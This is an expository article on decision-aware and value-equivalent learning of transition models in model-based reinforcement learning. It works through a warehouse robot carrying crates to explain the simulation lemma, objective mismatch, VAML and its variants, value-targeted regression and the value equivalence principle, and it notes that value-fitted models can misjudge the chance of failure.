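# Value-equivalent and decision-aware learning of transition models

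## Transition models and the purposes they are fitted to

A transition model gives the probability of each next state after an action in a given state. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards how to act, the program uses such a model to predict the likely results of an action before taking it. The program usually learns the model from recorded experience, and a learned model is never exact. Traditional methods try to match the environment everywhere, as closely as the data allow. Decision-aware learning instead weights the model's errors by their effect on values, policies or decisions, and tolerates errors that have no such effect. This can produce a small model that works well for planning but is badly wrong about everything else, including things people will want to know, such as the chance of an accident.

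### A robot with a stack of crates

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the transition probabilities, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Take a warehouse robot that carries a stack of crates and earns one unit of reward per metre:

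| Load | Speed | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady | fast | 2 | steady 0.9, wobbling 0.1 |
| steady | slow | 1 | steady 1 |
| wobbling | fast | 2 | steady 0.5, dropped 0.5 |
| wobbling | slow | 1 | steady 0.9, dropped 0.1 |
| dropped | either | 0 | dropped 1 |

A policy is a rule that chooses actions from states. Its value function V gives the expected discounted sum of future rewards from each state. With γ = 0.9, consider the careful policy of driving fast when the load is steady and slowly when it wobbles. Its values satisfy

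V(steady) = 2 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(steady) + 0.1 V(wobbling)]

V(wobbling) = 1 + 0.9 × [0.9 V(steady) + 0.1 × 0]

which gives about 17.8 and 15.5. From a steady start, always driving fast is worth 14.6 and always driving slowly 10, and no policy beats the careful one.

The right-hand sides of these equations are an instance of the Bellman operator, the map that takes any function f of states to the expected immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of f at the next state:

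(T f)(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) f(s′)

Here π is the policy, r is the reward and P is the transition probabilities. Applying the operator once to f = 0 gives 2 for the steady state and 1 for the wobbling state, and applying it again gives 3.71 and 2.62. Each application multiplies the largest remaining error by at most γ, so the sequence converges to the value function, the only function the operator leaves unchanged. The transition probabilities affect this calculation only through the expected value of the next state, which can be the same for very different probabilities.

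### Maximum likelihood and limited capacity

Most learning methods fit the model without using that average. They use maximum likelihood, which chooses the model M̂ that makes the observed transitions most probable by maximising the mean of log M̂(s′ | s, a) over the recorded steps. If the model is a table with an entry for every state and action, the fitted probabilities are the observed frequencies. Twelve drops in a hundred slow steps with a wobbling load give an estimated drop probability of 0.12, and more data will bring the estimate closer to the true 0.1.

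Real state spaces are too large for tables, and a model with limited capacity has to be wrong somewhere. Suppose the robot's camera also sees a warning lamp that is lit on every second step, and that the model can represent only one of two regularities: the alternation of the lamp, or the effect of speed on a wobbling load. Treating the lamp as a coin toss lowers the log-likelihood by 0.69 on every step. If nine in ten of the recorded wobbling steps were slow, ignoring speed lowers it by about 0.04, and only on the rare steps when the load wobbles. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the model that represents the lamp. For a wobbling load, this model predicts a drop with probability 0.14 at either speed, and since driving fast covers more ground, planning with it produces a policy of always driving fast. The value of that policy is 18.1 under the model, but its true value is 14.6.

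More experience will not fix this. As the robot keeps driving fast, fast steps come to dominate the record and the pooled drop probability rises towards 0.5. That is correct for fast driving but far too high for slow driving, so the model now predicts the value of the robot's current policy correctly, yet planning with it still selects the wrong policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes the general case. When the model class excludes the truth, the agent's beliefs settle on the model in the class with the smallest statistical distance from the truth, weighted by what the agent's own behaviour lets it observe, and more data of the same kind does not change them.

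Many current systems use a latent model, which predicts a learned internal representation of the state instead of every detail of the observation. The best-known example is MuZero, a game-playing program. The training loss determines what information the representation keeps.

### The simulation lemma

The classical argument for making a model accurate everywhere is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* as a step in analysing an exploration algorithm. The lemma applies to a process with N states, a planning horizon of T steps and a maximum return G over that horizon. If every transition probability and mean reward in the model is within α of its true value, with α of the order of (ε/(NTG))², then every policy's value in the model is within ε of its true value from every starting state.

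Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the form now in common use. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, let the model have the correct rewards, and let ε_T be the largest total difference, over all states and policies, between true and modelled next-state probabilities. Then

|V(s) − V̂(s)| ≤ γ ε_T / (2(1 − γ)²)

where V̂ is the value computed in the model. A total difference of ε_T means that the model has put ε_T/2 of the probability in the wrong place. Each such mistake costs at most 1/(1 − γ), the largest value any state can have. The mistake can also recur at every step, and this contributes the second factor of 1/(1 − γ).

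The condition on the transition probabilities does not depend on any policy or reward function, so the same bound covers every policy and every reward in the permitted range, including rewards that nobody had in mind when the data were collected. Lobel and Parr show that the guarantee extends to planning, since the best policy in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound.

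The guarantee also requires a very accurate model. With γ = 0.99 the largest possible value is 100, and a model that misplaces one per cent of the probability in each state (ε_T = 0.02) gets an error bound of 99, which guarantees almost nothing. The bound is this large partly because the old proof in effect lets the misplaced probability add up to more than 1. Lobel and Parr corrected this, and their bound for the same model is about 50. That bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because they give an example that attains it. In their example, the true system stays forever in a state with reward 1, while the model moves one per cent of the probability at each step to a state with reward 0. To guarantee an error of at most 1, out of a maximum value of 100, the model may misplace only about one part in ten thousand of the probability in every state.

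The number of visits to each state that Kearns and Singh prove sufficient also grows quickly. It rises with the fourth power of NTG/ε, so doubling the number of states multiplies it by sixteen. Collecting that much data is infeasible for a robot whose states are camera images. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues from the tightness result that progress requires a different learning objective, since better analysis of the same gap can bring little further improvement.

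Maximum likelihood training does not even ensure that the lemma's premise holds, because it limits the average error over the recorded data but not the error in the worst state. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, cite a version of the lemma for this situation. Its bound has one term for the average model error on the data and another for the distance between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. A likelihood-trained model therefore has a guarantee only for policies that resemble past behaviour, which is a problem when the goal is to improve on it quickly.

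### Objective mismatch

A loose guarantee need not matter if better prediction brings better control in practice. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether it does. They worked with PETS, a method that trains neural networks by likelihood and chooses each action by searching over action sequences inside the learned model. They collected 1,000 models of cartpole, a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart, and 2,400 of half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. For each model they recorded the reward its controller earned, averaged over ten trials, and its log-likelihood on three kinds of data. Lambert and colleagues report these correlations between likelihood and reward:

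| Task | Expert runs | Data gathered while learning | Data from the whole state space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 0.59 | 0.34 | −0.06 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.19 |

A weak correlation is not very surprising on data spread over the whole state space, because such data overlap little with the states a working controller visits. The 0.07 correlation for half-cheetah partly reflects an unrecoverable failure in early trials, which splits the rewards into two clusters.

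Lambert and colleagues' second experiment leaves less room for other explanations. They took a cartpole model whose controller earned a reward of 176 and searched the weights of the model's last layer, about one per cent of the total, for settings that lowered the reward, with a large penalty for any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98 while the likelihood improved slightly. This shows that models with excellent likelihood but poor reward exist close to good ones, though not how often ordinary training finds them. Lambert and colleagues call the underlying problem objective mismatch, because the model is trained on one objective and the controller that uses it is judged on another.

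In a small test of reuse in the same paper, the researchers took models learned while keeping the cart at the centre of its track and used them to plan how to hold it at other positions. Control worked near the centre and deteriorated as the target moved into regions with less training data. As a partial remedy, they also tried giving more weight in the loss to transitions near the optimal trajectory. This improved performance when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the optimal trajectory in advance. Value-aware losses, which penalise errors in the expected value of the next state, are meant to target the relevant errors without that knowledge.

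The mismatch has persisted since the small networks of 2020. *Not All Errors Matter* (2026) reports an experiment that added noise to one decision-relevant variable of a model and ran 240 episodes. The agent succeeded in 197, ended in a hazard in 35 and ran out of time in 8, but the total prediction error did not reflect any of this variation. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) measures the same problem in latent models trained to predict their own encoding of the next observation. Yu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making* (2026) that a globally accurate model is sufficient for planning but not necessary, and that it is unattainable with finite capacity.

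Prediction can still be a sound target in principle. Some of the trouble comes from scoring predictions one step at a time when planners chain many steps together. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) changed only the loss. Across 18 dynamical systems, losses that scored whole stretches of trajectory, with a rule less sensitive to outliers than likelihood, gave better long-range predictions than one-step likelihood. Wei and colleagues add that one-step data are theoretically sufficient for a planner that keeps track of its full uncertainty about the model. Such a planner generally requires too much computation to be practical. Training for longer-range prediction can therefore help, but with finite model capacity, reducing some errors still means accepting others.

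### Failure as a value

So far, "value" has meant metres travelled, but a value function can also measure safety. Suppose the reward is 1 when the robot drops the crates and 0 at all other times, and the episode ends at a drop. Without discounting, the total reward is 1 if the robot drops the crates and 0 if it does not, so its expectation, the value function, is the probability of a drop. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) sets up failure this way. For episodes that continue after a failure, *Safe reinforcement learning for probabilistic reachability and safety specifications* (2020) adds a marker to the state that records whether the trajectory has been safe so far, so that only the first failure counts.

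Without discounting, the probability that the crates eventually drop is 1 under both the careful policy and always driving fast, so it does not distinguish them. A discount of 0.9 is equivalent to ending the episode at random with probability 0.1 after each step. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) sets out this interpretation for the probability of staying safe. The value is then the probability of a drop before the episode ends, which takes ten steps on average. From a steady start, it is 0.08 for the careful policy and 0.30 for always driving fast. Discounting also ensures that repeated Bellman updates converge, which the undiscounted safety equation does not guarantee in general. *Learning to be Safe* (2020) trains a neural network on a discounted failure probability of this kind.

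A fitted quantity is a value, cost or probability, such as a failure probability, that the training loss forces a model to predict correctly. If the loss depended only on metres travelled, the failure probability would be an unfitted property, which can be computed from the model but was not used in training it.

Suppose one row of the true transition probabilities in the crate example is changed, so that slow driving with a wobbling load leads to a steady load with probability 0.254, leaves it wobbling with probability 0.746, and never drops it. The expected value of the next state under the careful policy is still 16.06. Planning in the altered model therefore finds the best policy and predicts its value without error, although three quarters of the probability in that row is assigned to the wrong next states. Maximum likelihood would rule the model out at the first recorded drop at slow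 speed, because the model gives that drop zero probability. A loss that compared only the expected values of next states under the careful policy would be the same for the altered and true models. The altered model also gives a zero chance of a drop under that policy, which raises the question of what such a model can be used to predict besides the quantity it was fitted to.

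## Value-aware model learning

The Bellman operator uses the transition probabilities only to average a function over next states. In *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017) turned the error in that average into a training loss. They argued that fitting a model by likelihood is overkill because it doesn't account for the decision problem or the algorithm that will solve it. Their method, value-aware model learning (VAML), is the starting point for most later losses of this kind.

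### The error in expected next-state value

Suppose a planner already has the reward function, and take any function V of states. A Bellman update of V in the environment and one in the model, which has probabilities P̂, contain the same reward, so they differ only by γ times

Δ(s, a; V) = Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V(s′)

If V is the right value function, the average of Δ² over the recorded states and actions is a sensible loss, and it can rank models very differently from likelihood. The crate robot's limited model could represent either the warning lamp or the effect of speed on a wobbling load. The lamp has no effect on future reward, so a model that represents speed and treats the lamp as a coin toss has a Δ of zero everywhere. The model that represents the lamp and ignores speed predicts a drop with probability 0.14 for any wobbling load. At the careful policy's value function,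 its Δ is 0.7 for slow driving and −6.4 for fast driving. Its mean Δ² on wobbling steps is about 4.6, mostly from the one step in ten on which the robot drove fast. The model that represents speed therefore has the lower value-aware loss, and planning with it gives the careful policy.

The difficulty is that V itself depends on the unknown transition probabilities. VAML gets around this by taking the worst case over a class F of functions that the planner might produce:

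L(P̂) = average over (s, a) of max_{V in F} Δ(s, a; V)²

A low loss then means that the one-step error is small, on average over the data, for whichever function in F is the right one. The loss is stricter still because the worst function may differ across state-action pairs.

Relying on a single guess at V would be risky. The altered crate model, in which slow driving never drops a wobbling load, has no error at the careful policy's value function. But at the value function of always driving fast, which is 14.6 for a steady load and 8.6 for a wobbling one, it predicts an expected next-state value of 10.1 instead of the true 13.1. If F contains both functions, the loss rules out the altered model.

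The choice of F therefore determines how selective the loss is. If F holds only constant functions, Δ is zero for every model, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. If F holds every function between −c and c, the largest possible |Δ| is c times the total difference between the true and modelled probabilities, so a low loss again requires accuracy everywhere. A standard inequality bounds that total difference in terms of the statistical distance that maximum likelihood minimises. A model for which this distance is very small therefore also has a low value-aware loss, but a low value-aware loss is compatible with a very poor likelihood.

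Training uses the recorded next state s′ in place of the true distribution, so the loss compares V(s′) with the model's average Σ P̂ V. Sampling can shift the minimum of such a loss away from the correct model, and *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) examines which variants avoid this. A more immediate obstacle is finding the worst-case value function. Farahmand and colleagues derived the gradient of the loss for value functions that are linear in a set of features, but this search is a hard optimisation problem when F is a class of neural networks.

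### Fitting the model to the current value estimate

Farahmand (2018), in *Iterative Value-Aware Model Learning*, removed the worst case by following the planner's calculation. Value iteration applies the Bellman operator repeatedly, with the best action in each state, and so turns an estimate V₀ into V₁, then V₂, and so on. Computing V₁ requires only that the model average V₀ correctly, and computing V₂ requires only that it average V₁ correctly. Iterative VAML therefore fits a new model each time:

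1. Collect transitions from the environment and add them to the data.
2. Choose the model that minimises the mean of (V_k(s′) − Σ P̂ V_k)² over the data.
3. Use that model for one Bellman update, which gives V_{k+1}.

For the crate robot, let V₀ be the best immediate reward, which is 2 for a steady or wobbling load and 0 for a dropped one. The first model has to get the drop probabilities right but can confuse steady with wobbling. The altered model predicts an average V₀ of 2 for slow driving with a wobbling load, where the true average is 1.8, so the first iteration's loss penalizes it. As the iterations continue, V_k approaches the careful policy's value function, for which the altered model has no error, and the loss no longer distinguishes it from the true model. Because each iteration refits the model, the final model need not keep the drop probabilities that the first one got right.

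For a single iteration with n independent samples, Farahmand proved that the learned model's mean Δ² exceeds that of the best model in the class by at most a term of order n^(−1/(1+α)), where α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger for more complex model classes. With unlimited data, the method therefore does as well as the best model in the class. The bound for the whole procedure uses the best model for each value function separately, so the class needs to contain a good model for each function the planner might produce, whereas the original VAML needs a single model that is good for all of them.

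The bound for the whole procedure also contains a coefficient that compares the states and actions that future policies might reach with those in the data. It is infinite if some sequence of policies can reach state-action pairs that the data never cover. Farahmand left experiments to later work, and much of the practical difficulty turned out to come from coverage.

### From one-step error to value error

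A small one-step error limits the error in the whole value function. Let V be the true value function of a policy, V̂ its value function in the model, and T and T̂ the two Bellman operators. Suppose that one update in the model, applied to the true value function, is wrong by at most e in every state. Write ‖f‖ for the largest absolute value of f over all states, so that the assumption is ‖T̂V − TV‖ ≤ e. Since T leaves V unchanged and T̂ leaves V̂ unchanged,

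‖V̂ − V‖ = ‖T̂V̂ − TV‖ ≤ ‖T̂V̂ − T̂V‖ + ‖T̂V − TV‖ ≤ γ‖V̂ − V‖ + e

The last step uses the fact that a Bellman operator multiplies the largest difference between two functions by at most γ. Collecting terms gives

‖V̂ − V‖ ≤ e / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, the value error is at most 1, out of a maximum value of 100 if rewards lie between 0 and 1. The simulation lemma requires nearly exact probabilities in every state to guarantee the same accuracy. This bound holds however much probability the model misplaces, as long as its updates at V are within 0.01 of the true ones.

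*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) gives an exact relation of the same kind. The error in a policy's value equals γ/(1 − γ) times the average error in expected next-state value, over the states and actions that the policy visits in the true environment. This relation measures next-state value with the model's own value function V̂, which a planner can compute, whereas the proof above uses the unknown V.

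VAML minimises the mean squared error over the data, not the largest error. A root-mean-square error of 0.01 allows an error of 1 on one recorded step in ten thousand, which may be the important step if failures are rare. It also allows any error in states that the data never cover.

The bound is also weaker for choosing a policy than for predicting the value of a given one. Suppose e bounds the one-step error at the optimal value function for every action. The values computed in the model can then be too high by e/(1 − γ) in one state and too low by the same amount in another, so a single choice based on them can lose up to 2e/(1 − γ) in value. This loss can recur at every step, for a total of up to 2e/(1 − γ)². With the same numbers as before, the total is 200, which is twice the largest possible value, so the bound gives no guarantee. Farahmand's bound for iterative VAML also contains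 the factor 1/(1 − γ)².

### Smooth value functions and the Wasserstein distance

A natural choice for F is a class of smooth functions. A function is Lipschitz with constant C if its values at two states differ by at most C times the distance between them. Asadi, Cater and colleagues (2018), in *Equivalence Between Wasserstein and Value-Aware Loss for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for this class the VAML loss at each state and action is

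(C × W)²

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the true and modelled distributions of the next state. This distance is the least work that turns one distribution into the other, if moving some probability costs the amount moved times the distance it travels. By a classical duality theorem, W is also the largest difference in expected value that any function with Lipschitz constant 1 can produce. Allowing a constant of C multiplies that difference by C, and VAML squares it.

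Asadi and colleagues also proved that the value functions a planner computes are Lipschitz if the rewards are Lipschitz and γK < 1. K is the largest factor by which one step can increase the distance between two states, where the distance after the step is the Wasserstein distance between their next-state distributions. With γ = 0.99, K has to stay below about 1.01. Many physical systems break this condition. When a balanced pole begins to fall, for instance, small differences can grow by much more than one per cent per step. The value function may still be Lipschitz in such systems, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

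The equivalence links VAML to a well-studied distance, but VAML loses most of its selectivity because the class contains every function with Lipschitz constant C, whatever the task. Changing the reward can change C, but that scales every model's loss by the same factor, so the best model depends only on the distance between states. Suppose that a lit and an unlit lamp are a distance of 1 apart, and so are a steady and a dropped load. Treating the lamp as a coin toss then gives W = 0.5 on every step. Ignoring speed gives an error only when the load wobbles, with W = 0.04 for slow driving and 0.36 for fast driving. The Wasserstein loss therefore selects the model that represents the lamp, as maximum likelihood did. A much shorter distance for the lamp would reverse the choice, but setting it requires knowing beforehand that the lamp is irrelevant. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) make the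 same general point in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, that the chosen distance determines which states an algorithm treats as similar.

Smoothness also helps explain why ordinary squared-error prediction often works well enough. Jiang notes that if the value function in the model changes by at most L per unit of distance, a predicted state within distance δ of the true one causes a value error of at most Lδ. This argument is of little use where the value function changes sharply, such as near the boundary between a wobbling stack and a fallen one.

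### Keeping every model that fits the value targets

Iterative VAML fits each model to the latest value estimate. Ayoub, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Value-Targeted Regression*, kept the earlier estimates as well, and this let them prove a guarantee for the whole course of learning. Their agent acts in episodes of H steps and starts with a family of models that contains the true one. The family might be all mixtures of d known models with unknown weights. In each episode the agent does the following:

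1. Among the models still in the set, pick the one with the highest optimal value from the starting state, and follow its best policy.
2. After each step, record the value that the current value function gives to the state actually reached. This number is the value target.
3. Find the model that predicts all past value targets with the smallest squared error, and keep every model whose predictions are close enough to that model's.

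Optimism means always planning with the most favourable remaining model, which tests that model where errors matter. If the model overestimates the value of an action, the agent takes the action, the targets come out lower than predicted, and the model eventually drops out of the set. Old targets stay in the sum along with the value functions that produced them, so to remain in the set, a model has to average many different functions correctly, at least where the agent used them.

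Ayoub and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward that the agent misses by not following the best policy from the beginning. After T steps in total, with mixtures of d models, the regret is at most of order

d √(H³T)

up to logarithmic factors. The number of states and actions does not appear. The regret per step shrinks towards zero, so poor early value targets cannot hold the agent back forever. They also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a regret below the order of √(HdT), which is lower by a factor of H√d. For the same algorithm, *Logarithmic Regret for Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) proved that expected regret grows only with the logarithm of T when some fixed margin separates the best actions from all others.

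The guarantee covers only reward, so a model with the wrong drop probability can stay in the set indefinitely if it predicts the value targets correctly. The guarantee also depends on optimism. When Ayoub and colleagues replaced optimism with occasional random actions, value-targeted regression did worse than ordinary model estimation. With optimism, it needed less data. They thought it quite plausible that some mixture of the two losses would do even better, but they could not show the trade-off with their theory.

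### Value estimates away from the data

Early results with neural networks on continuous control tasks were discouraging. Lovatto, Bueno and colleagues (2020) found in *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods* that a value-aware model did not ensure better performance on the task. *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that simply replacing likelihood with a value-aware loss worked well only on easy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart.

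*Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) traced much of the trouble to the value estimate. A value network's outputs are meaningful only near the states it was trained on. Elsewhere they are arbitrary, and some happen to equal the value of the true next state. A model can therefore achieve a low loss by predicting a state that never occurs. The next update of the value network changes its output for that state, so the two values no longer match. Because the loss has many separate minima, gradient descent may not correct the model.

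One experiment used a simulated pendulum, with a sequence of value functions from a separate learning run and data spread evenly over the state space. A linear model trained with iterative VAML remained stable and had the lowest value-aware error. A neural network with one hidden layer of 16 units fitted the first value function well, then diverged rapidly once the value function changed. Its predictions had settled on states the pendulum cannot reach. The even spread of the data did not prevent this, because nothing in the loss kept the predictions near the data.

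Their alternative, VaGraM, evaluates the value function only at observed next states. If the predicted state ŝ is close to the observed state s′, the difference in value is approximately the slope of V at s′ times the prediction error:

V(ŝ) − V(s′) ≈ ∇V(s′) · (ŝ − s′)

Squaring the right-hand side gives a loss that no longer depends on values at invented states, but it lets errors in different dimensions cancel. If V rises by 2 per unit in the first dimension and by 1 in the second, a prediction that is 1 too high in the first and 2 too low in the second has zero loss. So does one that is 100 too high and 200 too low, for which the approximation is worthless. VaGraM therefore squares each term before adding:

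Σ_j (∂V/∂s_j)² (ŝ_j − s′_j)²

VaGraM's loss is squared error with a weight for each dimension and each data point, and the weight is large where the value function is steep. VaGraM gives up some of VAML's selectivity in return for stability, since it penalises errors that would have cancelled under VAML. The altered crate model also depended on errors cancelling, because its shortage of recoveries offset its missing drops.

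In their main experiments, Voelcker and colleagues changed the model's loss in an existing algorithm and tested it on the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. With the usual networks of four layers and 200 units per layer, VaGraM and maximum likelihood did equally well. With two layers of 64 units, the likelihood-trained model could not keep the hopper upright even for a short time, while VaGraM kept almost all of its original performance. In a second test, they added irrelevant dimensions with their own erratic dynamics to the observations. Both methods coped with five extra dimensions. With 15, VaGraM earned much more reward than maximum likelihood. With 20, neither method reliably stabilised the hopper, because the value network could no longer separate the relevant dimensions from the rest.

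These results fit the theory well, since value-awareness should help most when the model is too small or the observations contain distractions. Some of the advantage with small networks comes from VaGraM's use of a deterministic model, since a deterministic model trained on plain squared error also beat the probabilistic baseline, though VaGraM did better than both. The case is weaker on a wider set of simulated robots. After finding a bug in their code, Voelcker and colleagues reran those experiments and found VaGraM level with the baseline on the half-cheetah and a two-legged walker, but unstable on a four-legged robot called Ant, where the slopes of the value function varied sharply between data points. Normalising the value network fixed the instability but made performance worse on the other two robots.

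Other losses focus on the policy gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises expected reward fastest. Many learning algorithms follow this gradient to improve a policy. A policy-aware loss trains the model so that the gradient computed with the model matches the gradient in the environment. A related gradient-aware method keeps the likelihood loss but weights each recorded transition by its effect on the gradient. Voelcker and colleagues judged in 2022 that these methods had scaling problems similar to VAML's and had not shown strong results outside toy settings.

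Value estimates are noisier when the input is a camera image. *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control* (Tomar, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) studied six simulated control tasks with distracting videos in the background. The baseline was a standard learning agent with two additional losses, one for predicting the next reward and one for predicting the next latent state. Training the transition model against the agent's value estimates instead gave worse results than the baseline, both with and without reward prediction. The suggested reason is that value estimates are noisy when the images contain distractions, which makes them a poor target for learning a stable latent state.

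The baseline is value-aware in a loose sense, because predicting rewards ties the latent state to the task. When Tomar and colleagues removed reward prediction, the model could minimize the transition loss by mapping every image to the same latent state, and performance fell. Rewards come directly from the environment and do not change as the agent's value estimates improve, but a single reward carries little information about later steps. In a walking task, for example, the reward may depend only on the position of the robot's centre of mass, while choosing good actions also requires knowing the angles and speeds of its joints.

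## Value equivalence and which models are interchangeable for planning

Several different models can have a value-aware loss of zero. The altered crate model, in which slow driving never drops a wobbling load, has zero loss, like the true model, if the loss contains only the careful policy's value function. Farahmand studied how to find a model with a low loss and how much data this takes. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) described the whole set of models with zero loss and how that set depends on the policies and functions in the loss.

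Their definition starts from a choice of policies and of functions of the state. Two models are value equivalent for that choice if

T_π v = T̃_π v

for every chosen policy π and every chosen function v, where T_π and T̃_π are the policy's Bellman operators in the two models. A model here consists of a reward function and transition probabilities. If the rewards are the same, the condition is that both models give the same expected value of v at the next state, from every state, when the policy picks the action. The functions can be anything: value functions, the features of a function approximator, or the indicator of a single state, which is 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere.

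A planner that uses only the chosen policies and functions gets identical results from any two equivalent models. We can therefore choose between them on other grounds, such as which one is smaller or easier to learn.

### How the set of equivalent models shrinks

Each added policy or function imposes another condition, which can remove models from the equivalent set but not add any. The true model meets every condition, so it stays in the set as long as the model class contains it.

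Adding functions or policies to the requirement does not always rule out more models. If a model gives the correct averages of v₁ and v₂, it also gives the correct average of 3v₁ − 2v₂, because averaging is linear. A model that is value equivalent for a list of functions is therefore value equivalent for their span, the set of all their linear combinations. Policies combine in a similar way, separately in each state. If a policy drives fast with probability 0.3 when the load is steady, its update there is 0.3 times the update for fast driving plus 0.7 times the update for slow driving. It is therefore enough to include one policy per action, which takes that action in every state, to cover all policies.

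Grimm and colleagues put no restriction on the result for functions, but it holds for all linear combinations only if the model's rewards are correct. Suppose that γ is 0.9 and that in some state the model's reward is too high by 0.9, while its average of v is too low by 1. The errors cancel in the update of v. In the update of 2v, the error in the average doubles while the error in the reward stays the same, so the updated value is too low by 0.9. When the model also learns the reward, the result holds only for combinations whose coefficients sum to 1, and *Approximate Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and Singh, 2022) restricts it to these combinations.

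If the rewards are known, counting parameters shows how fast the set shrinks. Let |S| be the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For m policies and k functions, the 2020 paper proves that the dimension of the equivalent set, which is the number of parameters left free, is at most

|S| (|S||A| − mk)

The functions have to be linearly independent. The policies have to be independent too, in the sense that none is a state-by-state combination of the others, and this limits m to |A|. With 10 states, 2 actions and m = 2, the bound is 10 × (20 − 2k):

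| Functions | k | Parameters left free, at most |
|---|---|---|
| The constant function | 1 | 180 |
| The constant function and two value functions | 3 | 140 |
| Ten independent functions | 10 | 0 |

The transition probabilities of this process fill a table of 200 entries, one for each of the 10 next states after each of the 20 state-action pairs. The constant function requires the entries for each pair to sum to 1, which is true of any set of probabilities, and leaves 180 parameters free. Each further independent function adds one equation per pair and so removes 20 parameters. Ten independent functions span all functions on ten states, so they leave only the true model.

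The policies matter as much as the functions. If the only policy takes the same action in every state, the model's predictions for the other action are unconstrained, leaving 90 free parameters no matter how many functions are added. A larger process with 250 states and 3 actions has 186,750 free parameters, and when the policies cover all three actions, each function lowers the bound by only 750.

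The collapse to a single model also matters for recovering a model from a trained agent. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) tries to recover an agent's internal world model from its action values, policy and rewards, without assuming that the functions and policies are rich enough to leave only one model.

### An equivalent model that never fails

Suppose an action can lead to one of three states: G, with a value of 10; M, with a value of 5; or F, a failure with a value of 0. In the environment, the action leads to G or F, each with probability one half. A model predicts M with certainty.

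| | G | M | F | Expected value | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The two are value equivalent for this value function, and no amount of data will separate them if the loss compares only expected values. Other models tie with them as well. Any equivalent model has to satisfy

p_G + p_M + p_F = 1

10 p_G + 5 p_M = 5

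Subtracting five times the upper equation from the lower one gives p_G = p_F. An equivalent model's failure probability, p_F, can therefore be anything from 0 to 0.5. The true value is 0.5, so every other equivalent model underestimates the probability of failure. If the environment always led to M, the true value would be 0, and every other equivalent model would overestimate it.

If the indicator of F is added to the fitted functions, the model must also satisfy p_F = 0.5, because the indicator's expected value is the failure probability. Then p_G = 0.5 and p_M = 0, which are the true probabilities. The constant function, the value function and the indicator are three independent functions on three states, so their expected values determine all three probabilities. If the action could also lead to a fourth state, the model would still have the correct failure probability, but some of the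 other probabilities could be wrong.

A value function that heavily penalises failure partly constrains the failure probability by itself. If F had a value of −90, the true expected value would be −40, and the model that always predicts M would no longer match it. Equivalent models would then need a failure probability between 0.474 and 0.5. The range is this narrow because failure dominates the expected value, and it would be much wider if failure were only about as bad as an ordinary poor outcome.

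The indicator determines only the chance of failure on the next step. A crate model could have the correct chance of a drop on the next step in every state, yet never have a steady load start to wobble. Under the careful policy, this model predicts that a load that starts steady will never drop, while the true probability, with a discount of 0.9, is 0.08. To get the longer-run probability right, the model also has to average the right function of the later states.

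### Functions that a planner needs

Planning by value iteration also requires the model to average each function in its sequence correctly. Grimm and colleagues proved that a planner reaches the same solution with the model as with the environment if the two are equivalent for all policies and for functions that span a suitable set. This set must contain the planner's starting function and be closed under Bellman updates, meaning that updating any function in the set under any policy gives a function that is also in the set.

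They illustrate this with a three-state process. Every move into state 1 earns a reward of 1. States 2 and 3 always lead back to state 1, and the choice between actions a and b matters only in state 1. Because the same thing happens in states 2 and 3, a planner that starts by giving them the same value will always do so. The model therefore never has to distinguish them. Two functions, the constant and the indicator of state 1, are sufficient.

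This example also shows how maximum likelihood can choose the wrong action. Suppose that, for moves from state 1, the model class can represent only distributions with equal probabilities for states 1 and 3. The table lists the probabilities of moving from state 1 to states 1, 2 and 3:

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |
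| Value-equivalence loss | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 |

The best policy is to stay in state 1 as often as possible, so action a is better than b. Maximum likelihood matches the probability of state 2 and splits the rest equally, which gives action a only a 0.3 chance of staying, so planning with this model selects b. The value-equivalence loss depends only on the chance of staying. No model in the class can reach the true chance of 0.6, but 0.5 is close enough for planning to select a.

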